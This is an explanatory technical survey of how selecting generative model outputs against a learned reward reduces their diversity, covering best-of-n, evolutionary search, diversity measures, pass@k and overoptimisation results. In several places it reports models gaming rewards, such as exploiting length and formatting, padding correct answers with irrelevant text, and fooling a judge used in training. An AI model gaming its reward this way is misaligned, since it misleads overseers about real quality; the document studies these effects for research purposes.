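# Loss of diversity when model outputs are selected against a learned reward

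## What selection against a learned reward does to a set of outputs

A generative model, such as a language model or an image model, can produce many different outputs for one request. Developers often use a second model, called a learned reward, to score these outputs and decide which ones to return, develop further or train on. As this selection grows stronger, the surviving outputs tend to become more alike. Sometimes they are alike because they are all correct. In other cases, the selection has discarded alternatives that were just as good, or has kept outputs that share a feature the learned reward scores too highly. Researchers try to distinguish these cases, find their causes, and limit the harmful ones without losing the quality gained through selection.

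### The generator, the learned reward and the true reward

The generator is the model that produces the candidates. For any request, some outputs are likely and others rare, and the generator draws each candidate at random according to those probabilities. An evaluator is anything that scores candidates. It can be a learned reward, a language model acting as judge, or an ordinary program, such as one that runs code against tests.

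A learned reward, also called a reward model, starts from human or other judgments. People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each a calibrated mark, as *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) notes, so developers mostly collect comparisons. They then fit a model that gives each output y to a request x a score r(x, y). The usual assumption, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is that people prefer an answer y⁺ to an answer y⁻ with probability

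exp r(x, y⁺) / [exp r(x, y⁺) + exp r(x, y⁻)].

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by two points wins about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. In a typical example, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) starts with a language model with 72 billion parameters, adds a small output layer that gives a single number, and trains for one pass through the comparisons.

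The formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding five points to the score of every answer to a request changes no prediction, so a score of seven means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats a reward model as a proxy and advises against reading its raw score as an absolute measure of value.

The proxy stands in for the true reward, the quality one wants. Nobody can compute the true reward for most requests, so experimenters use a substitute. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) used an established reward model as the true reward and trained much smaller reward models on its labels. The "true" reward in such experiments is itself a learned score, which limits how far the results apply to human preferences.

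The last basic quantity is the search budget, the amount of generation and scoring spent before an output is chosen.

### Four ways of selecting

The simplest method is best-of-n, which draws n outputs independently and returns the one with the highest score. Selection happens once, on finished outputs, and does not change the generator.

Selection can also begin before an output is finished. A system scores several partial answers, drops the weak ones and uses its remaining compute to continue the others. Dropping a partial answer removes every finished answer it could have led to. This method is also more demanding for the evaluator, which must score unfinished answers. A standard reward model is trained on its score at the end of the answer, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that developers discard its outputs at earlier positions. To score partial answers,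 developers may instead train a process reward model, which scores the individual steps.

Evolutionary search repeats selection over generations. It scores a population of candidates, keeps the better ones and makes variants of them for the next generation. Older systems made variants with fixed operations such as random mutation, while current ones often use a language model to rewrite a whole candidate based on earlier results, as *PACEvolve* (2026) describes. In the smallest version, the population is a single candidate, which is replaced by a variant if the variant scores higher.

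Finally, developers can train the generator on the outcome of selection, so that high-scoring outputs become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The best-known case, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps: train a language model to follow requests, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). The loss of diversity compounds over rounds because the candidates for the next round come from a model that has already lost variety. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that a common preference-training method reduced diversity more when the model kept generating its own training data than when the data stayed fixed.

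### Collapse, convergence and hacking

Diversity collapse is a large fall in the number of meaningfully different outputs that remain after selection or training. The term applies whether or not the lost outputs were valuable. Suppose a model answers an arithmetic problem sixteen times and gives ten different totals, nine of them wrong. An evaluator that keeps only the correct total reduces the ten distinct answers to one without losing anything useful.

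In one study of real models, how much of the collapse was this harmless depended heavily on the task. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared the base version of Olmo 3, an open language model, with versions that had received further training. It measured variety among all answers and among only the correct ones, on six tasks with answers that a program can check. In a test of following format instructions, 83.4% of the lost variety was also missing among correct answers. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the share was under 10%, so almost all of the apparent collapse there was the disappearance of errors.

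Mode collapse occurs when a generator concentrates probability on a few kinds of output, and it can exist before any selection takes place. Identifying it requires a standard of comparison. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's outputs with a target distribution and uses the term when they resemble one another more than the target's outputs do. Some models are too varied by the same standard.

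Premature convergence occurs when a search settles on one kind of solution while clearly better ones remain attainable. Suppose a search for paper aeroplanes that fly far produces an early dart that flies ten metres. Its descendants fill the population, and broad-winged gliders disappear because their first versions flew only five metres, although later versions would have reached twenty. A population made up entirely of darts does not prove premature convergence, since darts might have been the best design. *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (2026) therefore compares a narrowed search with a reference solution from outside it before concluding that the search is stuck.

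Reward hacking is a rise in the score that comes from errors in the evaluator rather than from better outputs. Khalaf and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for selection so strong that the true reward falls while the score keeps rising. Reward hacking concerns quality and can happen without any loss of diversity. For example, if a learned reward overrates essays with citations, the selected outputs could be a hundred essays on different subjects, each with its own argument and an invented citation. Diversity can also be lost without reward hacking. Suppose a perfect reward gives an arch bridge and a suspension bridge the same score because they are equally good. If the system always returns whichever comes first in its list, and arch bridges come first, it will never return a suspension bridge.

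### Three causes of narrowing

The bridges show the first cause, which is selection itself. Any rule that returns one candidate discards the others, even those that are equally good. The same holds in training. Lanchantin and colleagues observe that if several outputs earn the same top reward, putting all probability on one of them is optimal for an objective that only maximises reward. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a grid with four equally high peaks, using a programmed reward that was exact by construction. A standard reinforcement learning method put most of its probability on a single peak, even with an added term that encourages randomness.

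Errors in the reward also reduce diversity, because selection favors outputs that share an overrated feature over the rest. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists response length, Markdown formatting and emojis among the overrated features that language models exploit. *GARDO* (2025) describes reduced diversity as a significant consequence of reward hacking in image generators.

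Such errors do more damage under selection than an ordinary test of the reward would suggest, because selection favours candidates whose quality the reward overestimates. If sixteen answers have the same true quality and the reward's errors are normally distributed around zero, the scores are right on average, but the top score goes to the answer with the largest positive error. That score is on average 1.77 standard deviations too high; with four answers, it is 1.03 too high. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item. If true quality also varies, with variance s² against an error variance of e², and both are normal and independent, then on average only a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of the winner's scoring lead over the average candidate reflects better quality, which is half when the variances are equal.

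This also happens with evaluators other than learned rewards. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test questions with known answers. The only error in the scores was chance variation from the small sample. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 new questions by 13 to 20 points when the test set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

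A reward's errors also matter more at the top of its scale than on average. Selection returns only high-scoring outputs, so misranking two mediocre answers seldom changes the result, but a poor answer wrongly scored at the top gets selected. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports exact calculations for an idealised training procedure. A reward that ranked only the best tenth of answers correctly came close to the ideal result at moderate training strength. With a reward that reversed the order of the best answers, quality collapsed as training went on.

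The winner's curse guarantees that the chosen output will fall short of its score, but not that harder selection will make outputs worse. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that strong selection does not lower true quality if errors are independent of quality and extreme errors are rare enough. They suspect that real declines occur because errors and quality are not independent, and outputs that attract large errors also tend to be bad.

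The remaining cause is the generator's own tendency to repeat common outputs. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. With no evaluator choosing among the answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, and the rest formed a long tail of other comparisons. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 1.1 million poems from 16 models. Stock words and rhymes were common, but the rare outputs varied widely.

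Outputs can also lose diversity without a reward when a model repeatedly reworks them. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models mutate small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change without scoring it. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the mutations led back to a program structure that had already appeared. A conventional operator that swaps in random pieces of program showed no comparable convergence, so the narrowing came from the language models and their prompts.

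The causes are sometimes hard to separate. A generator's habits come partly from earlier training. Karouzos and colleagues measured a 62% loss of variety in one line of Olmo 3 models as it learned to imitate the answers of only two other models, before any reward was used. The reward can also pick up such habits. According to research reviewed in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, annotators tend to prefer answers to which a base model already gives high probability, even among equally correct ones. A reward that perfectly reproduces their choices will therefore still favour the conventional answer. This counts as an error only if the true reward is something other than what annotators choose.

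Still, the distinction matters, because a remedy for one cause may do nothing for another. A more accurate reward will not keep the suspension bridge in the selected set, because its score was already right. A rule that reserves places for different kinds of output will keep it, but cannot keep a kind that the generator never produces. If the reward is faulty, the rule may also preserve several different ways of exploiting the fault. Making the generator's outputs more varied helps counter its tendency to produce the same kinds of output, but it also supplies more unusual candidates, some of which the reward may badly overrate.

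### What narrowing costs in practice

The most obvious harm is the loss of alternatives. When Lanchantin and colleagues asked a Llama model for random fictional people, it gave the first name Astrid more than 10% of the time. In a creative writing test by Karouzos and colleagues, a language model judge preferred the fully trained Olmo models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but sixteen stories on one prompt amounted to only about 2.6 distinct stories, down from 6.9 for the base model. Each reader gets a better story, but there is less variety across readers. Switching to another model may not help much. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found whole phrases in common between product descriptions by DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, though Schaeffer and colleagues argue that much of the similarity the study measured comes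 from answering the same prompt.

A less visible effect of lost diversity is that outputs share the same errors. A common way to improve reliability is to sample many answers and take the most frequent. This works only if the samples do not all fail together. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting among sixteen answers improved accuracy by 24% for the varied base model and 0.4% for the narrowed reasoning model, partly because the reasoning model was already right 93% of the time. But on TruthfulQA, which is built around popular misconceptions, voting made every model in the study less accurate, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

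In evolutionary search, loss of diversity can stop the search from improving. *Relay, Don't Route* (2026) followed 60 runs of language-model-driven evolution over 100 generations each and found that progress was concentrated near the start. By itself this is weak evidence of premature convergence, since a search also slows down when it has nearly reached the best possible solution. *PACEvolve* observed more directly that searches that did not make progress in their first few iterations stayed in a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves. Adding variety is not enough to fix this. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) found that the novelty of a model's proposals explained almost nothing about how well its search performed, and that the good searches kept making small improvements.

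## Measuring variety and checking whether the score can still be trusted

Before selection starts, it is worth recording how varied the generator's candidates are and how closely the score follows quality. Without both records, nobody can tell later whether a narrow set of winners came from the selection, from errors in the reward, or from a generator whose candidates had little variety to begin with.

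### Wording, meaning and approach

Outputs can differ in wording, meaning or underlying approach, and a set can be varied at one level and uniform at another. For *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 80 pairs of correct solutions to mathematics problems and had two people judge whether each pair used the same approach, meaning the same mathematical tools, set-up and point of view. The two judges agreed on 80% of the pairs. Two common automatic measures often did not match the human labels. One compares short runs of words, and the other compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists.

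Correct solutions to the same problem share much of their text whatever their approach (the median word overlap was 61%), which hides real differences in approach. Conversely, changes as slight as rewriting y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0 were enough to make solutions with the same approach appear less similar than solutions with different approaches. In a larger test, solutions were grouped by approach using a language model judge that matched the human labels on 85% of pairs. Existing measures could usually distinguish sets with one approach from sets with two, but were much worse at distinguishing two from three.

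Variety can be measured more reliably in generated programs. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, ran programs on the same inputs and counted two as the same if all their outputs matched. This test needs no learned model to judge similarity, but it only detects differences in what programs do, so two sorting programs that use quite different algorithms count as the same.

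The embedding model determines which differences an embedding-based diversity measure detects. A model trained to recognise writing style will miss a loss of variety in subject matter. *emb-diversity* (2026), a software tool with 22 embedding-based measures, makes this dependence on the model explicit.

### Which outputs to compare

A system's outputs can vary across prompts without varying within a prompt, for example if it gives everyone who asks for a joke the same joke and everyone who asks for a poem the same poem. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, draw this distinction for best-of-n and argue that variety across prompts survives selection. Their evidence is thin. They measured the ratio of distinct words to total words only at n = 2, and it rose slightly for one model (from 0.100 to 0.103 in one setting) and fell slightly for the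 other (from 0.120 to 0.113). Variety across prompts also depends heavily on the prompts themselves, so it can stay high even when the answers to each prompt lose their variety.

Measuring variety within a prompt takes more work. One run of best-of-n returns one output, so the whole selection has to be repeated many times on the same prompt. Fifty winners from fifty runs can then be compared with fifty candidates drawn at random from the same pools. The random set shows how varied the generator's outputs are before selection, and the gap between the sets shows how much variety selection removed. The sets should be equal in size, since most measures change with the number of outputs.

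Invalid outputs also distort the comparison. Shypula and colleagues sampled 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks. Base models looked more varied by embedding distance than models trained on human preferences, but many of their programs did not run. When the researchers counted only distinct programs that ran without error, the preference-trained models came out ahead because so many more of their programs worked. Among working programs alone, though, those models repeated themselves more than models trained only to imitate examples. The number of distinct valid outputs per attempt is useful to someone paying for attempts, and the amount of repetition among valid outputs is useful to someone studying collapse.

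### Counting kinds

If a person, a program or a judge can sort outputs into kinds, the simplest summary is the effective number. With pᵢ as the share of outputs in kind i, it is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Suppose 49 of 50 candidates are of one kind and one is of another. The entropy is 0.98 × 0.020 + 0.02 × 3.912, or about 0.098, and its exponential is 1.10. With 25 of each kind the effective number is 2. A plain count gives two in both cases and so misses the near-total loss of one kind. (The effective sample size, which describes how evenly a search spreads weight over its candidates, is a different quantity.)

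The effective number doesn't measure how different the kinds are from each other. If two recipes for tomato soup are sorted as separate kinds, they count as much as a soup and a cake. The effective number also doesn't show which kind is disappearing, so each kind's share should be reported with it.

### Measures that work without a list of kinds

Distinct n-grams are the cheapest alternative. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or word pieces, and the measure divides the number of different n-grams in a set by the total number. Ten copies of a sentence score a tenth of what the sentence scores alone. Longer outputs repeat more n-grams by chance, so the raw ratio penalises length, which is awkward when the reward favours long answers. Karouzos and colleagues used a corrected version, which divides the number of different n-grams, U, by the number expected from T random draws out of a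 vocabulary of size V:

U / [V(1 − (1 − 1/V)ᵀ)].

The correction does not address paraphrase. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) reports results on a benchmark of small sets of human-written responses labelled as more or less diverse. Distinct n-grams separated the two classes with about 74% accuracy, and sentence embeddings with 83 to 90%.

Mean embedding distance averages one minus the similarity over all pairs of outputs. It is popular, but it can easily score a few tight clusters as more diverse than an even spread. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives an example with 16 points in a unit square. Putting four points in each corner gives a mean distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while spreading them evenly over the square gives 0.71.

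Two other measures use the whole table of similarities at once. The Vendi score, introduced in *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022), extends the effective number to outputs without fixed kinds. It divides the n × n matrix of similarities by n and finds the eigenvalues, which add up to one and describe how much of the set lies along each independent direction. The score is the exponential of their entropy. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) proves that if outputs of one kind are identical and different kinds have nothing in common, the eigenvalues equal the shares of the kinds, so the pool of 49 and 1 again scores 1.10. Partial similarity gives values in between, so two outputs with a similarity of 0.5 score 1.75.

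Determinant-based diversity is the determinant of the similarity matrix, which equals the squared volume of the shape that the outputs' embeddings span. Near-copies have embeddings that point in almost the same direction, which flattens the shape and lowers the determinant.

For example, one set of four travel suggestions might have two near-copies about Kyoto and two about Lima, with a similarity of 0.99 between suggestions for the same city and 0 between suggestions for different cities. Another set might have four different cities, with a similarity of 0.4 between any two suggestions.

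| Measure | Two tight pairs | Four different cities |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Vendi score | 2.06 | 3.26 |
| Determinant | 0.0004 | 0.48 |

Mean distance is higher for the two tight pairs because the large gap between them outweighs the tiny gaps inside them, but the determinant is about 1,200 times higher for the four cities. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, found the same failure in training. They rewarded a language model for varied city recommendations and sampled it 100 times. Two cities dominated when the bonus was mean distance, while the determinant produced the most varied recommendations of the methods they compared.

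One exact duplicate makes the determinant zero, so nine different answers plus one repeat score the same as ten copies of one answer. Chen and colleagues avoid this by adding the identity matrix before taking the determinant. The determinant and the Vendi score can also change in the wrong direction. In one example from Mironov and Prokhorenkova, raising one similarity in a set of three from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the determinant from 0.278 to 0.312, though the items have become more alike. In another, moving a point away from its neighbours lowers the Vendi score from 1.941 to 1.916, because with cosine similarity a vector that turns far enough starts to line up with the opposite direction. Mironov and Prokhorenkova require that a measure increase when any distance increases, be higher when a new item is added than when a duplicate is, and change continuously. None of the measures they reviewed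 meets all three requirements, and the two they constructed take too long to compute.

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures on sets of 10,000 items while varying the number of kinds, the evenness of their shares or the distance between them. They advise against mean distance, whose average correlation with the true ordering was about half as high on Wikipedia sentences as on simulated data. Their best single choice was Graph Entropy, computed from a network built over the embeddings, with an average correlation of 0.88 on the sentences, followed by the Vendi score at 0.77. The log determinant ordered simulated sets perfectly by the distance between kinds, but its correlation on real text was only 0.24. The rankings of individual measures changed with the embedding model, and a typical selection problem involves a few dozen long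 answers rather than 10,000 sentences.

Khoriaty and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't use embeddings. A base language model processes the outputs one after another, and the measure records how hard the last one is to predict given the earlier ones. If the last one is easy to predict, it shares something with the others, even if no one has named what they share. Random noise is also hard to predict, so a second factor lowers the score of implausible text. On the version of the human-labelled benchmark where the measure did best, it reached 85% accuracy, compared with 90% for sentence embeddings. The score also depends on which language model is used. With one model, a set of scrambled texts scored higher (0.29) than a comparable coherent set (0.19).

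Because any measure of diversity can mislead, researchers should choose their measures before seeing the results. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) fixed a group of measures in advance, using several embedding models and an n-gram score. Readers should give little weight to absolute values, which can change with the formula and with how the outputs are prepared. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) found 12.0, 8.0 or 6.0 effective designs among the same 73 websites, depending on the formula, and cropping the screenshots raised the highest figure to 16.3. Error bars can also mislead, because the usual bootstrap resamples outputs with replacement, which creates duplicates and makes every set look less diverse than it is.

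### Pass@k

For tasks with a reliable checker, many researchers track pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In practice, evaluators draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two correct answers in ten attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the formula assumes independent attempts, which rules out candidates that a search has derived from one another.

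Pass@k can reveal narrowing that average accuracy misses. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem half of the time. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but at k = 10 the first still scores 0.5 and the second scores 0.999. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the whole curve, from k = 1 to k = 256, because training can raise pass@k at small k and lower it at large k. The curve is still a summary, since *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that each point on it is a weighted average over a fuller description, the share of problems that a model solves at least a given fraction of the time.

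Pass@k measures only success, so a hundred copies of one correct proof score the same as a hundred different correct proofs, a limit that *LUMOS* (2026) also notes. Variety of approach does help a model reach a correct answer, however. Lee and colleagues built candidate sets of equal size from problems with at least three workable approaches, and the sets that covered more approaches had higher pass@k.

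A learned reward changes what the figure means. For instruction-following, Chen and colleagues use the same name for the highest reward-model score among n responses. That score rises with n whether or not the responses improve.

### Plotting the score against the budget

The average top score cannot fall as the number of candidates grows, even if the scores are pure noise, so a rising score is no evidence that selection works. A more useful plot shows at least two curves against the number of candidates, preferably doubling that number at each step. One curve is the score used for selection, and the other is a measure of quality not used for selection. If both rise, the extra candidates are improving the selected outputs. If the score rises while quality stays flat, selection from the extra candidates is mostly picking up scoring errors. If quality falls as the score rises, selection is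 exploiting flaws in the reward.

Adding the effective number of the winners to the plot helps separate the causes of narrowing. If variety falls while quality still rises, the loss may be acceptable, or there may be no loss if only bad outputs have disappeared. Falling variety with a rising score and stalled quality suggests that the winners increasingly share some feature the reward overrates. Selection among equally good outputs can also reduce variety, so telling the two apart requires inspecting the winners.

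Verma and colleagues studied watermarks, hidden statistical patterns in a model's choice of words, which made models less truthful and changed how often they refused requests. They proposed repairing this damage with best-of-n selection using a learned reward. The winners' reward grew with n much as theory predicts for normally distributed scores, but the theory describes only the highest score and would fit equally well if quality never changed. Stronger evidence of quality came from a separate language model judge, which rated the winners' truthfulness at n = 4 as equal to or better than that of answers without a watermark. These checks used at most four candidates, so they don't show whether score and quality diverge when n is larger.

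An independent measure can also be too narrow. One watermarked model in the same study, Phi-3-Mini, gave fewer unsafe answers, but its refusals of harmless requests rose sharply. Counting only unsafe answers would have made this look like an improvement.

### Evaluators kept out of the selection

The second curve often comes from another evaluator. Lee and colleagues show why that evaluator must not be used in training. They trained a small language model with a reward for correct answers plus a bonus for using approaches that a language model judge, Qwen, considered different. The model learned to write solutions that Qwen counted as different but a GPT judge with no part in training did not. The average number of approaches in 16 correct solutions fell 18% by Qwen's count (from 2.03 to 1.66) and 38% by the GPT judge's count (from 2.30 to 1.43). Training without the diversity bonus left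 more variety by the GPT judge's count, 1.79 approaches.

Simpler diversity measures fail in the same way once they become targets. In another of their experiments, a training method kept its measure of textual variety high while the number of different approaches fell. About 81% of the later gain in textual variety came from solutions that used the same approach in different words.

A held-out evaluator stops being independent once someone uses its results to make decisions, such as choosing the budget, the reward or the stopping point, because it is then part of the selection. The final figure then needs fresh prompts and another evaluator.

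Shared errors are harder to detect. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons can both learn that annotators liked long answers, and their agreement then makes the mistake look correct. In the earlier case, where errors vary as much as true quality, only half of a winner's scoring lead is real, so a winner that leads by two points on the selection score is one point better on average. Suppose a second evaluator's errors vary by the same amount. If its errors are independent of the first evaluator's, it gives the winner an average lead of one point, which is correct. If half of the error variance is common to both evaluators, the average lead is 1.5 points. If all of it is common, the lead is the full two points and the check reveals no error.

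Verma and colleagues repeated their main results with a second reward model and compared the first one's training data with their test data. Two collections appeared in both, so they used only the parts set aside for testing. The reward model had therefore not seen the test examples, but it may still share their biases, because the set-aside part of a collection usually reflects the same annotators' habits as the rest. Evaluators built from different people's judgments, or a program where one can do the job, give a better check than a second reward model built from the same judgments.

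Having people rate a sample of outputs avoids the quirks of reward models, provided the raters do not know which outputs the reward selected. The raters can still make the same errors as the reward if they resemble the people whose choices trained it. The sample is also small. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near one half is five percentage points. If a fault affects 1% of selected outputs, a sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of missing it.

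### Re-running and inspecting the winners

Scoring the winners again is useful when the first scores depended partly on chance, as with a small set of test questions or a judge whose verdict varies from run to run. The new scores weren't used to pick the winners, so the average drop estimates the winner's curse, which is how much luck inflated the winners' first scores. A learned reward usually gives the same text the same score every time, so scoring it again adds no information. Programs can be tested on new inputs, which also exposes solutions that fit only the original tests.

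Reading the selected outputs reveals faults that no one thought to measure. It works best when they are compared with a random sample from the same candidate pools, because a feature matters only if selection has made it more common. If headings appear in 20% of candidates and 90% of selected outputs, removing the headings and scoring the text again shows how much of the higher score came from them. Only human judgments can show whether readers prefer the headings.

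Chen and colleagues ran into this kind of problem when they combined a diversity bonus with a reward that checked only the final answer. The model learned to answer correctly and then add irrelevant text, which made its responses look more varied. An accuracy curve would not have revealed this, because the answers were correct. They switched to a learned reward for these tasks, which removed the loophole but introduced the learned reward's own errors.

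## Choosing how many candidates to draw

In best-of-n, the search budget is the number of candidates, n. A larger n raises the average top score but takes proportionally more compute. Whether the returned output also improves depends on where the learned reward makes mistakes, and the loss of diversity depends on how scores differ between kinds of output. Much of this can be calculated without running experiments.

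### How selection changes the output distribution

Let F(t) be the chance that a single candidate scores at most t. The highest of n independent candidates scores at most t only if all n do, which has probability F(t)ⁿ. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the probability of returning a single output y. If no two outputs tie, best-of-n returns y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, where F(y) is the chance that one draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower.

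Let u be the share of the generator's outputs that score below a given output. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1 on this scale, and best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at u by nuⁿ⁻¹. At n = 16, outputs at the very top become 16 times as likely and those at the 90th percentile about 3.3 times as likely. Outputs below the 83rd percentile become less likely, with a median output about 2,000 times less likely.

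KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over returned outputs, of the logarithm of that multiplier, which is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u for a winner is −1/n, so the divergence from the generator is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The table also shows how far the winning candidate's score exceeds the average when scores follow a normal distribution.

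| Candidates | Winner's average percentile | Lead in standard deviations | KL formula in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 99% | 2.51 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 3.24 | 5.91 |

Returns diminish quickly, since going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises the score less than going from 1 to 4. No other method could do much better for the same divergence from the generator. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that a normally distributed reward cannot rise by more than √(2K) standard deviations when that divergence is at most K nats. The limit is 1.92 standard deviations at the divergence produced by 16 candidates and 3.44 at the divergence produced by 1,000.

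Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one scoring higher. Selection can at most return the better output every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n gets. The formula gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n.

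The bound is tight when the candidates rarely include duplicates. If no output has a probability above δ, the bound overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is negligible for long texts sampled freely. It overshoots badly when the top-scoring output has probability ε and nε is much greater than one, as happens with short answers and with generators that have severe mode collapse.

Length also limits how much drawing more candidates can help. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses outputs whose quality is an average over many independent parts. Good and bad parts tend to cancel out, so candidates differ little in average quality, and the number of candidates needed for a fixed gain grows exponentially with the number of parts. If the quality of each part has a standard deviation of one point, raising the average by half a point takes about 11 candidates when there are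 10 parts and about two million when there are 100. Selecting part by part avoids this exponential growth but requires scores for unfinished outputs.

### A flaw in one output in a hundred

Suppose 1% of a generator's answers contain an invented quotation, and the learned reward scores all of these above every other answer. If n candidates are drawn and the highest-scoring one is returned, it will contain an invented quotation whenever at least one candidate does, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This probability is 15% at n = 16, passes 50% at n = 69, and reaches 63% at n = 100 and over 99.99% at n = 1,000.

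An ordinary accuracy test barely detects this. Only about 2% of random pairs of answers contain exactly one answer with the flaw, so a reward that ranks all other pairs correctly would be right on at least 98% of pairs.

The example is also a worst case, so it is useful for choosing n. Best-of-n can only return an output the generator has drawn, so a flaw that occurs with frequency p reaches the user with probability at most np, however bad the reward is. If one output in a million has the flaw and n = 1,000, that probability is at most 0.1%. A team that can estimate how often the generator produces a serious flaw can therefore choose n to limit the risk without knowing anything about the reward.

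In the same example, true reward can rise and then fall as n grows. Suppose the quality of answers without the flaw follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the reward ranks those answers perfectly, and flawed answers have an average quality of 0. At n = 16, the returned answer is on average 1.50 points better than a single random draw. The gain peaks at about 1.53 near n = 22, drops to 0.92 at n = 100 and is almost zero at n = 1,000, while the average score keeps rising. Even at the peak, about 20% of the returned answers have the flaw, so the n with the best average quality may still be unacceptable if the flaw is serious.

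*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward that always ranks outputs correctly is optimal for best-of-n at every n. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) points out that best-of-n does no better than a random choice if scores are unrelated to correctness.

Most rewards fall between these extremes, and a rare good answer can be hard to select even when the reward is informative. *Majority of the Bests* points out that best-of-n returns a correct answer only when the top-scoring correct candidate outscores the top-scoring wrong one. Suppose 1% of answers are correct, scores are normally distributed, and correct answers score one standard deviation higher on average. With 1,000 candidates, a correct answer is almost certainly among them, but best-of-n returns one only about 15% of the time. There are about ten correct answers and 990 wrong ones, and the best score among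 the 990 is usually higher than the best among the ten. Pass@k at k = 1,000 would be nearly 100% here, so it is a poor guide to how well selection with a learned reward will work.

### The 2022 measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a rise and fall of this kind with language models of the GPT-3 generation. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they treated the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward, which they called the "gold" reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They set aside 10% of the pairs for testing, trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, and ran best-of-n against each.

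With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the average gain in gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, where it still predicted the results well.

The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). Because divergence grows with the logarithm of n, a modest shift in the peak greatly changes the best number of candidates. A peak at d = 2 corresponds to about 147 candidates. Cutting β by a third would move the peak to d = 3, or about 22,000 candidates, but would raise the gain at the peak by only 50%.

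Larger reward models did better. As the models grew, both coefficients changed smoothly, and β, which governs the decline, fell. More training data also helped, though less predictably. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same 2,000 four times did not. Generator size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion parameters, since its answers were better to begin with, but gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

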